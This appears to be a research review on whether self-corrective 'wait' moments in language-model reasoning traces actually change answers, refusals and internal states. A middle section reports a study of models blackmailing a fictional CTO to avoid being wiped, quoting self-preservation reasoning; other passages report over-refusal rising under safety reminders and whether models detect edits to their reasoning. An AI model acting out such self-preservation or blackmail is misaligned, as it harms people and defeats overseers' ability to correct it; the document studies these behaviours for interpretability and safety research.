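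The problem mainly affects the quarter of switches that occur while the outcome is open, because answers at locked prefixes vary so little that 100 of them give a fairly precise estimate. Averaging Δ over all switches could reveal small effects that tests of individual switches miss, but the paper reports only the share of switches that passed the test.

Chance can also make an ineffective switch look effective. Such false positives should point in the wrong direction about as often as in the right one. Only 2% to 13% of the few switches that looked effective pointed in the wrong direction, so chance can account for at most about 4% to 26% of them, and the rest are real.

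### Forced answers and continued thinking

The stance test seems to rely on forced answers. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), which uses a similar method on other tasks, describes the text that forces an answer as itself an intervention. This text pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept deliberating.

Forced answers can make a reflection look decisive even when the model would nearly always have written something similar. Because the method may overstate the effect of reflections, the low share of effective switches is more convincing.

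Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can miss the influence of sentences that start an important line of thought. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared forced answers with free continuations on ten difficult mathematics problems, using a distilled model with 14 billion parameters. Calculations appeared to have the largest effect when the model had to answer after every sentence, but sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty had more influence than calculations when the model could continue freely. The uncertain sentences included those in which the model went back on an earlier step. A calculation can change the forced answer at once, even if an earlier plan had already made that calculation inevitable.

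A test with forced answers may therefore underrate self-correction. The problem is probably smaller for the stance test, because its later cut comes at the end of the whole stretch, after the concern has had time to take effect. The stance test would still miss a concern that led the model to examine the request neutrally for several sentences and reach a better decision later.

Cutting a trace doesn't always stop the reasoning, either. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the marker that ends the trace into the output of four reasoning models, and the models sometimes kept reasoning where the answer should have been. If this also happens with refusals, some of the supposedly immediate answers include further reasoning. Letting the model finish its trace from both cut points would show how much the choice of method matters.

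### Removing an idea from the whole trace

Free continuation also has a drawback, because the model may write the same idea again in other words. If the experimenter removes "Wait, could this be misused?", the model might next write "Someone could use this to stalk a partner." The refusal rate would then hardly change, even if the model refuses only because its trace mentions possible misuse somewhere.

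Macar and colleagues deal with this by using three related measures. *Counterfactual importance*, which they take from *Thought Anchors*, compares the outcomes when the trace contains a sentence *S* with the outcomes when the model writes something different in its place:

importance(*S*) = *D*_KL[ *p*(*A*′ | *T* ≉ *S*) ‖ *p*(*A*) ]

Here *p*(*A*) is the distribution of outcomes with *S* in the trace, and *p*(*A*′ | *T* ≉ *S*) is the distribution when the model instead writes a sentence *T* with a dissimilar meaning. A separate program measures similarity by converting sentences into lists of numbers and comparing them. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If the model refuses 50% of the time without *S* and 60% of the time with it, the divergence is about 0.02. Unlike Δ, the divergence doesn't show the direction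 of the change.

*Resilience* is the number of times the experimenter has to resample before the content of the sentence stops reappearing. Each time a similar sentence appears later in the trace, the experimenter resamples from that point and checks the new text. An idea that the model keeps returning to therefore has high resilience.

*Counterfactual++ importance* uses the same formula as counterfactual importance, but includes only continuations in which nothing similar to *S* reappears. It therefore measures the effect of removing the idea from the rest of the trace, not just one statement of it.

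### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario that Anthropic researchers published in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. It learns from the emails that the firm's chief technology officer is about to wipe Alex and is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancels the wipe. Their traces often contain statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like the motive.

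For each of four models, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Self-preservation statements were the easiest kind to remove, and usually did not reappear after one to four attempts. Removing them from the whole trace hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). With only two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of about two to four percentage points.

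Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing the officer to threaten him with exposure, had a larger effect. The most important plans also tended to reappear after the researchers removed them. Ordinary counterfactual importance had given all kinds of sentence roughly similar scores. Researchers who replaced each sentence only once could easily have concluded that statements about survival mattered as much as plans.

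The result is stronger because the researchers labelled a plan that emphasised survival as a self-preservation statement, which should have made that category look more influential. They also inserted self-preservation statements into traces, and this had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

They suggest that the statements are closer to rationalisations than causes, but they call this a null finding, not proof that self-preservation plays no part. The model's activations might still represent something like self-preservation even with the statements removed. The experiment also left in the emails announcing the wipe, so the threat could still influence the model even if writing about it made no difference.

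The high scores for plans call for more caution than the low scores for self-preservation, because a model that blackmails someone has usually written down a plan first. The continuations without such a plan will therefore mostly be ones without blackmail, and keeping only those comes close to selecting on the outcome.

The same would happen with safety reflections. Continuations that never mention misuse would mostly end in compliance, but an earlier phrase might have caused both the omission and the compliance. A low score is harder to dismiss, because this kind of selection tends to exaggerate the effect.

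### Doubts the model writes and doubts written for it

Removing a sentence tests whether the outcome depends on it, while inserting one tests whether it is enough to change the outcome. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical considerations, possible consequences or alternatives, along with pauses and questions about the current approach.

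They wrote some of the off-policy sentences by hand and took the rest from other models' traces or from the same model's other traces. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled possible next sentences from the model at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the final outcome. The on-policy ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The pattern was similar whether the researchers chose influential positions in the trace or random ones.

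In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan immediately after 65% of the inserted handwritten sentences and 67% of the on-policy ones. It ignored 25% of the handwritten sentences and 11% of the on-policy ones. But the handwritten sentences seldom changed the final outcome. The model seems to have returned to its earlier course, which Macar and colleagues describe as error correction.

A self-corrective sentence can change a model's plan without improving it. In one trace, the model had noted that only the technology officer could start the wipe. After the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?", the model reconsidered, though not on ethical grounds, and turned to using the officer's affair against him.

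Macar and colleagues suggest that the model treats an off-policy sentence as "not me" or "not relevant". Other evidence makes it unlikely that models openly recognise the tampering. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models had only a slight ability to detect edits, and were no better at detecting them in their own traces than in those of other models.

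*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether 14 models could identify replaced turns in a conversation. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an AUROC of 0.80 when asked directly. But when the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement. A model could still be influenced by a mismatch it doesn't mention.

A simpler explanation is that the inserted sentences fit poorly with the surrounding text. Sentences from the same model's other traces had as little effect as handwritten ones, so sounding like the model isn't enough. Even when the researchers used a program that could check the probability the model assigned to each sentence, the inserted sentences had less effect than on-policy ones, which the model generates itself at that point in the trace.

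Handwritten and on-policy doubts may also differ in content. One of the handwritten doubts was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could apply to anything. In one on-policy doubt, "However, that's speculative", the model dismissed the idea it had just proposed. Part of the difference in effect may therefore come from how specific the sentences are rather than from who wrote them. On-policy doubts can also be sampled only at points where the model sometimes expresses doubt, and it may be easiest to sway at those points.

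### What hand-edited traces can establish

Given these results, if a self-corrective sentence added by hand doesn't change what the model does, that is poor evidence that the model's own reflections have no effect, since it might still have acted on a doubt it raised itself.

The text that the experimenter leaves in place can also hide the effect of deleting a sentence. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models given completed reasoning mostly rely on the answer stated in it, even though they need the intermediate steps when they generate the reasoning themselves. If an experimenter deletes sentence 3 of the invented trace but leaves "I should not explain how to hide the tracking" at the end, the model will probably refuse. This would reveal little about whether the model needed sentence 3 to reach that conclusion.

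Editing a reasoning trace by hand sometimes changes what the model does. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) inserted first-person sentences, such as "I am a safe and responsible assistant", into the traces of several models. This increased refusals of unsafe requests by up to 40%. The sentences worked best at the start of the trace, perhaps because there was no earlier reasoning for them to contradict.

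Ri and colleagues tested a method called SafeRemind, which comes close to a human-written self-correction. It inserts "Wait, let me think again. Does this request involve potentially harmful content?" into the model's reasoning up to three times, each triggered by a sharp drop in the model's uncertainty about its next word.

| Model | Harmful compliance, without and with the reminder | Over-refusal, without and with the reminder |
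|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9%, 80.8% | 6.0%, 11.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6%, 32.5% | 21.2%, 44.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3%, 33.3% | 38.5%, 70.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5%, 21.3% | 44.9%, 49.2% |

A stock reminder can change what a model does. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, it more than halved harmful compliance. But it also made every model refuse more harmless requests. In Phi-4-Reasoning, over-refusal rose by 32 points while harmful compliance fell by only 14. The reminder seems to have made the models more cautious without making them better at deciding which requests were harmful.

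As with inserted opening words, SafeRemind's success doesn't show that the model's own reflections have the same effect, because the method adds the question to traces where the model might never have raised it.

The reminder may have worked better than the handwritten doubts in the blackmail scenario because it is a direct question about harm, and refusing is a familiar response to such a question. "I'm not sure about this" doesn't suggest any particular alternative to blackmail. Repeating the reminder may also help. The subject matter makes a difference too. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into mathematical reasoning, the model ignored 9% of the handwritten ones and 32% of the on-policy ones, the reverse of what happened with blackmail. They suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context, so a sentence from outside can be useful wherever it appears.

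## Do "wait" moments in mathematics and science improve answers?

A mathematics problem usually has a known answer, so when a model changes its answer partway through its trace, researchers can check whether it went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. With refusals, they can often see only that the outcome changed, because people can disagree about whether the model should have refused.

The best-known claim about such moments concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the model's responses grew longer and better during training, and DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" when the model began to reconsider what it had already written. Phrases such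 as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark this reconsideration.

The model may not have discovered this habit by itself. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the original model's training data could have included text from other companies' models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that they also toned down their humanlike descriptions of the model after comments from peer reviewers. The habit could still improve the model's answers, wherever it came from.

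### Counting changes of course

To test whether "wait" moments improve answers, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained three small models with DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 50 steps. All three models were given MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Versions of the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were also given cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, which involve sliding vehicles around a grid to let one car out. At every checkpoint, the models wrote eight traces per problem at each of four levels of randomness, more than a million traces in total.

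A trace contained a *shift* if it had both an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and a real change of plan. GPT-4o labeled whether the plan had changed, and doubtful cases counted as no shift. On 20 traces, its labels matched the human annotators' majority view 90% of the time, which is reassuring, though the sample is very small.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro reserve the term "Aha!" moment for something stricter. It occurs for a problem *q* at checkpoint *k* if three conditions hold:

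1. The model failed before: *P*ᵢ(correct | *q*) < δ₁ at every earlier checkpoint *i*.
2. It rarely shifted before: *P*ᵢ(shift | *q*) < δ₂ at every earlier checkpoint *i*.
3. Shifts now go with success: *P*ₖ(correct | *q*, shift) − *P*ₖ(correct | *q*) > δ₃.

The thresholds δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are normally 0.125. With eight traces per checkpoint, a rate below 0.125 must be zero, so a single earlier success or shift excludes the problem.

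In one case, found with looser thresholds, the problem was to find the minimum of 1/*a* + 1/*b* + 4/*c* + 16/*d* for positive numbers that add up to 1. After 850 training steps, one of the eight traces arrived at infinity, announced another strategy and reached the right answer, 64. The other seven traces were wrong. The gain is therefore 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, but it comes from a single trace, which might have succeeded by luck.

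The definition also requires the model to fail at earlier stages of training and succeed at a later one. This is closer to learning than to human insight, which happens within one person's attempt at a problem. The detector found such events in only 1.79% of samples.

Ordinary shifts appeared in 6.31% of all traces. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 2.57% in traces with a shift and 16.44% in traces without one. Much of this gap comes from pooling three very different tasks, so the results for each task are more informative. About 83% of the shifted traces were attempts at Rush Hour puzzles, and the model solved almost none of those puzzles with or without a shift.

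| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
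| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

In mathematics, every model did much worse when it changed its approach. In crosswords, the smallest model did better when it did so, perhaps because a cryptic clue has a misleading surface meaning that the solver has to abandon.

### Do shifts cause mistakes or follow them?

A model is more likely to get stuck on hard problems and to answer them incorrectly. Shifts in reasoning could therefore correlate with wrong answers without causing them.

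To allow for this, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used regressions that give each problem its own baseline, so that each trace is compared only with other traces for the same problem. In mathematics, the penalty for a shift shrank from 18.4 percentage points to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 37.9 to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama 3.1-8B. The difficulty of the problems therefore accounts for more than half of the raw penalty in all three models, but not all of it. In crosswords, the advantage fell from 10.5 points to 3.3, which could easily be due to chance.

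The rest doesn't show that shifts do harm, because traces for the same problem also differ before any shift occurs. Suppose a model makes an early mistake in 10 of 100 traces for one problem, and writes "wait" only in those 10. It gets 3 of them right, but would have got only 1 right without the shift. Of the other 90 traces, 63 are right. Shifting triples the model's chance of a right answer after a mistake, yet only 30% of shifted traces are right, compared with 70% of the others. A regression that controls only for the problem would estimate that shifting lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points.

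Separating the two would require comparing outcomes from the same prefix just before and just after the shift, as Ri and colleagues did for refusals. The regressions count against the idea that shifts usually rescue a failing answer, but they can't rule out that shifts often slightly improve the chance of a correct answer when the reasoning is going badly.

The traces also provide a rough test of whether "wait" is a true report of uncertainty. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

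*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*. If shifts reported uncertainty, they should be more common in traces with high average entropy. In crosswords they were: an increase of one standard deviation in entropy roughly doubled the odds of a shift. In mathematics it cut the odds by about 40%. But an average over a whole response says little about the moment when the model wrote "wait", and probes can follow a model's internal state much more closely.

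### Telling the model to reconsider

In a further experiment, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro queried the model again after each first answer, appending "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Its accuracy barely changed on crosswords and Rush Hour.

The gain doesn't hold for every model. The counts of changed answers also show how often the second pass corrected a wrong answer and how often it made a right answer wrong.

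| Model | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2%, 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1%, 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2%, 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. It gained overall only because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Qwen2.5-7B kept a larger share of its right answers, although that result comes from a much smaller set of traces. Llama 3.1-8B would have scored higher without revising its answers. SafeRemind had a similar drawback, since it also increased over-refusal.

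Even the improvement in the two Qwen models may not come from reconsidering. The added sentence also tells the model to think step by step, a well-known way to get better answers on a first attempt. The experiment could not separate these effects because it had no control with a neutral sentence, or with "step by step" but no "wait". Three other wordings gave similar results, but all three told the model that its reasoning was or might be wrong.

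The gain was 15.4 points for the fifth of traces with the highest entropy and 5.8 points for the rest. Part of this difference may be luck, because a second attempt tends to go better after an unusually bad first one, with or without a reminder.

### After the first answer

Models often keep reasoning after they reach an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this later reasoning in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every line that contained a possible final answer, and human checkers agreed with 94% of 426 such marks.

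In this study, a reflection is the text between one candidate answer and the next. It is confirmatory if the answer stays the same and corrective if the answer changes from wrong to right. For example, if a trace gives 12, then 12 again, then 15, and 15 is correct, the first reflection is confirmatory and the second is corrective.

More than 90% of reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected one. Text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

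These percentages make reflection look less useful than it is, because a reflection can't correct an answer that is already right. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B was right 97.4% of the time when it could finish its trace and 94.4% of the time when Kang and colleagues stopped it at the first candidate answer. Accuracy fell by only three points, but the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The program that looked for candidate answers may sometimes have stopped the model too early, which would exaggerate the loss. On the much harder AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 65.0%.

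The models produced more candidate answers on easy problems than on difficult ones, although this effort was most useful on the difficult ones, where there were more mistakes to find.

Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from reflective traces. They made six versions of the traces, cutting them after the first through sixth candidate answers, and trained two ordinary chat models on each version with the same total number of tokens. The models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of this gain came from better first answers, and later corrections added only 0.3 points. Training on traces in which a wrong answer became right was no better than training on traces that only confirmed a right one. A model can therefore learn the wording of self-correction, and even become more accurate, without getting better at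 correcting itself.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found shifts in only 6% of traces, while Kang and colleagues found much more reflection, but the two studies counted different things. Checking an answer counts as reflection but not as a shift, which requires a change of plan. The traces also differed greatly in length. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's prompt for mathematics limited responses to 750 tokens, while Qwen3-8B used 5,755 on average for the same problems. This limit may be why DeepSeek-R1 got barely half of the problems right, when strong reasoning models score above 95%, and it means d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's results apply best to short traces.

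Neither study captures small corrections made mid-solution, which could be among the most useful. If a model writes "Wait, that should be a minus sign" halfway through a calculation, it hasn't changed its plan or yet given an answer to reflect on.

Some uses of "wait" seem dispensable. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines reflections that merely affirm an already correct step. When a model began one of these, it had usually given the opening word a lower probability than at the start of other reflections, and in repeated runs from the same point it often continued the solution without one. Liu and colleagues then prevented five models from writing "wait" whenever the word had a low probability. Output became 8% to 19% shorter, with almost no change in accuracy. The models could still write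 "wait" where they gave it a high probability, so the result doesn't apply to reflections in general.

### Noticing a problem without solving it

Newer models correct themselves more often on some tasks, but they still leave many errors uncorrected. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven recent models 400 rebus puzzles, which represent a word or phrase through pictures and the arrangement of letters. Solvers often have to give up their first reading of a clue. Every model's final answers were more accurate than its first ones, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23% of its wrong first answers and changed 6% of its right ones to wrong ones, while the figures for Kimi K2.6 were 4% and 6%.

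Many traces contained a remark that a clue didn't fit the current answer. Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of these traces contained no effective revision afterwards. Models also found better interpretations and then dropped them. Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 653 of the 1,084 it found.

Guo and colleagues tested whether earlier reasoning was holding two Qwen models back. They took traces in which the models had noticed a conflict while favouring a wrong answer, then removed the reasoning so far but kept the puzzle and a summary of the conflict. Qwen 3.7 Plus then stuck with its wrong answer 25% of the time, compared with 57% when it could see its earlier reasoning. But it found the right answer only slightly more often (18% instead of 10%), so it often gave up the wrong answer without finding the right one.

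These results depend on other models' judgements about which interpretation was better. Some of the visible traces are also too short to contain much reasoning. Those from GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 105 characters, so the model could have made corrections that the traces don't show.

### The True-Thinking Score

The studies so far look at whether an answer changed after a reflection. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025, revised 2026), Zhao, Sun and colleagues instead measure how much each sentence of a trace contributes to the answer. They damage the sentence slightly and check whether the model becomes less confident.

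The researchers change any numbers in a sentence by up to 3 in either direction, or delete the sentence if it has none. They then add "The final result is" to force an answer, and measure the probability of *y*\*, the answer the model gives after its complete trace, whether right or wrong.

Let *C* be the steps before sentence *s*. *C*′ is the same text with damaged numbers, and *s*′ is the damaged sentence. The first comparison leaves the earlier steps intact and tests whether the sentence is necessary:

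*N* = *P*(*y*\* | *C*, *s*) − *P*(*y*\* | *C*, *s*′)

The second comparison damages the earlier steps and tests whether the sentence is sufficient to lead the model to the answer:

*S* = *P*(*y*\* | *C*′, *s*) − *P*(*y*\* | *C*′, *s*′)

The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is the average size of the two effects:

TTS(*s*) = ½ (|*N*| + |*S*|)

In this invented example, a model calculates 17 × 45 as 680 + 85 and gets 765. It then writes, "Wait, let me check: 450 + 315 = 765." The table gives the probability of 765 in the four conditions.

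| | Check intact | Check damaged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.99 | 0.97 | *N* = 0.02 |
| Earlier steps damaged | 0.61 | 0.05 | *S* = 0.56 |

The score is ½ (0.02 + 0.56) = 0.29. If the researchers had left the earlier steps intact throughout, they would have seen only the 0.02 difference and might have concluded that the check had almost no effect.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were checks. High and low scores alternated within the same trace, so a reader can't skip to the part that matters.

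The scores do reflect how much a step matters to the model's accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces, the model kept most of its accuracy. Its accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps.

They also studied cases in which a model wrote a correct check but still gave a wrong answer based on damaged earlier steps. Adding an activation pattern typical of high-scoring steps made the model answer correctly in up to about 51% of these cases. These checks contained the right information, but the model hadn't been using it.

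### Why a check that changes nothing can still be real

When a second doctor agrees with the first, the treatment stays the same. The second examination may still have been careful, and might have changed the treatment if the first doctor had been wrong. The treatment is *overdetermined*, meaning it has more than one sufficient cause, so removing either one would not change it.

A correct calculation followed by a correct check has the same structure. Each supports the answer without the other, so a test that alters only the check will show almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues also damage the earlier steps, which removes one of the two supports.

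But there may be a third, because a strong model can often solve an easy problem directly from the question, whatever the trace contains. If the probability of 765 stays at 0.99 even when both the calculation and the check contain errors, then *N* and *S* are both close to zero, and every step looks decorative. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks it. Damaging the check changed the probability of the answer by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were also damaged. A model that was practically certain of the answer anyway would be expected to show the same result. A high share of decorative steps on problems that are easy for recent models is therefore weak evidence that the same models would ignore their checks on harder ones.

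The form of the damage also matters. In the same example, the alteration changes a 1 to a 4 and several exponents in the check, so its steps no longer follow from one another. It is sensible to ignore a garbled check in favour of a sound derivation. The model also has to answer immediately, so when the two results disagree, it can't work out which one is wrong, as a careful person would.

A better test is how the model behaves when its first answer is wrong. Researchers could plant an error in the derivation and let the model continue, to see whether it writes a check, finds the error and corrects it. They can also compare, without planting an error, how often a model corrects wrong answers with how often it changes right answers to wrong ones, as in the results from Guo and colleagues. By this standard, Qwen 3.8 Max's reconsideration was useful on the rebus puzzles, although the model missed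 most of its mistakes.

A check that only confirms the answer doesn't change the result in that trace, but a habit of checking can still help across many traces by catching the few wrong first answers. Training a model to drop every confirmatory check might make no difference on most problems but lose those corrections.

### What carries over to refusals

Overdetermination also applies to locked prefixes. If a model was already almost certain to refuse a clearly harmful request, "Wait, could this be misused?" could still be a real check that confirmed the right decision. If the model was almost certain to comply and still does after writing the same sentence, the check has failed, as when a model identifies a rebus clue that doesn't fit and then keeps its wrong answer.

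In mathematics, models change course more often when they are struggling, which makes the shifts look harmful. This confound, which d'Aliberti and Ribeiro faced, would also affect comparisons of safety reflections, but in the opposite direction. Safety reflections probably appear more often in response to dangerous requests, which the model would tend to refuse anyway, so a simple comparison of traces with and without these reflections would make them look more effective than they are.

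Measuring repair and spoiling rates requires someone to decide which outcomes are right. Nearly everyone would agree about a request for help building a bomb or for an explanation of photosynthesis, but not about the request involving the mother's phone. One person might see a change from helping to refusing as a correction, and another as over-refusal. The rates are therefore hardest to establish for borderline requests, where reflection can most influence the outcome.

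Safety reflections may also be weaker checks than mathematical ones. A model can multiply 17 by 45 in two different ways, and it probably won't get the same wrong answer both times. When it reconsiders whether a request could be misused, it usually goes over the same few facts, so it can easily repeat a misjudgement.

The sufficiency test doesn't need an agreed right answer, but most safety reasoning contains no numbers to alter, so the steps have to be corrupted in another way. For questions about everyday knowledge, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite steps to make them subtly wrong, for example by replacing "bookstores" with "train stations". An experimenter could do the same to the invented trace, changing sentence 1 to "The user wants to share their own location with their mother" and removing the plan in sentence 2 to hide the notifications. The experimenter would then check whether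 the warning in sentence 4, that the same steps would let someone track a partner, still leads the model to refuse. If the model refuses with sentence 4 and helps without it, then sentence 4 can support a refusal by itself, even if deleting it from the original trace would have changed nothing.

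## Do internal states shift when the text announces a change of mind?

When a model writes "Wait, could this be misused?", the words imply that it was heading for one answer and has become less sure of it. Deleting or corrupting the sentence can show whether it affects the answer, but not whether this shift happened. To check that, researchers need evidence from outside the text, such as the model's activations.

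Most of the experiments use exam questions and puzzles rather than risky requests. A change of mind is easier to define there, since it means favouring a different answer.

### Predicting the answer partway through

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer before it finishes its reasoning trace. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions, MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. MMLU questions mostly require recall, while the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond usually take several steps of reasoning.

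The first method, an *attention probe*, applies learned weights to the activations of all the tokens so far and gives a probability for each option. The second is the forced answer. The third is a text-only monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the same part of the trace and names the option the model seems to favour. The monitor was instructed not to solve the question itself and to answer "N/A" if the text didn't yet lean towards an option.

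The researchers trained the probe to predict the answer the model would eventually give, whether right or wrong. On new MMLU questions, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted that answer correctly 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A simpler probe that read one token at a time was correct 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The answer therefore doesn't seem to be readable from every token, and a probe has to pick out the tokens that encode it.

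Boppana and colleagues define performativity as the gap between what can be read from the activations or forced answers and what the monitor can detect in the text. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were far ahead of the monitor at the start of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved together.

They quantified this by measuring how fast each method's accuracy rose during the trace and taking the difference between the two rates. Suppose that on easy questions the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 while the monitor's rises from 0.20 to 0.90. The rates are 0.10 and 0.70 per trace, so the difference is 0.60. If both methods gain 0.45 on hard questions, the difference is 0.

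| Model | Compared with the monitor | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Forced answer | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Forced answer | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The 0.417 is a difference between rates of improvement, not the share of the trace that was performed. The measure also ignores any constant lead, so a probe that stayed 15 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score 0, even though the text would be lagging behind the activations. The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-OSS-120B the figure falls by only about half.

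Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. When Boppana and colleagues tested smaller distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, probes at the start of the trace predicted the answers less accurately than they did for larger models. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model may have to work out an answer that a large model recalls from memory.

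Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces show the difference. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe put more than 90% on one option throughout. In another trace, the model had to say what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's probability for the answer that would be right in Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38 the model noted the difference between the two versions, and the probe switched to another option at about the same point, as we would expect if the model's report of a change of mind were true.

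### Do models waver when they write "wait"?

If announced changes of mind are usually real, they should be rare in traces where the model's internal belief stays steady. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step (in effect, every paragraph) in which the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. They report in their abstract that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief.

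The figures are less clear-cut. The researchers called a trace confident if the probe started at 90% or more for one option and never fell below that. On MMLU, 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces were confident. These contained 0.020 announced changes of mind per step, compared with 0.045 in the other traces. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Changes of mind were about twice as common in the less confident traces, which is a real difference but far from "almost exclusively". At DeepSeek-R1's rate, a confident trace of 50 steps would still contain one on average.

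The overall rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.038 per step. This implies that confident traces, in which the probe registered no real doubt at any point, contained about 28% of all steps and about 15% of all announced changes of mind. The other announced changes needn't have come with a large shift either, because a trace in which the probe started at 85% and climbed steadily would also count as less confident.

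When a probe gives an option 95%, the model's final answer is easy to predict, which isn't quite the same as the model being confident. A diner who always orders the same dish is easy to predict too, but may sincerely hesitate over the menu each time. Forced answers come closer to measuring the model's own confidence because they use the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

The difficulty of the questions could also explain the pattern without any self-knowledge. A hard question makes the final answer less predictable, and it may also resemble the questions after which "wait" often appeared in the training data. An outsider who knew only how hard each question was might then predict the number of "waits" as well as the probe does. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the words would be a poor guide to what happened on a particular occasion, even if they were more common on hard questions.

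### Which comes first, the shift or the words?

Timing provides a stricter test. If "wait" reflects a change in the model's state, the change should come before the word or with it. If the change comes afterwards, writing the word may have created the doubt.

Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of 20% in the probability of the leading option between two steps, and checked whether announced changes of mind clustered within ten steps of these shifts. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, announcements were about twice as likely after a shift as in stretches without one. Shifts were hardly more likely after an announcement than at other times, so in this case the announcement seems to follow the shift. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond.

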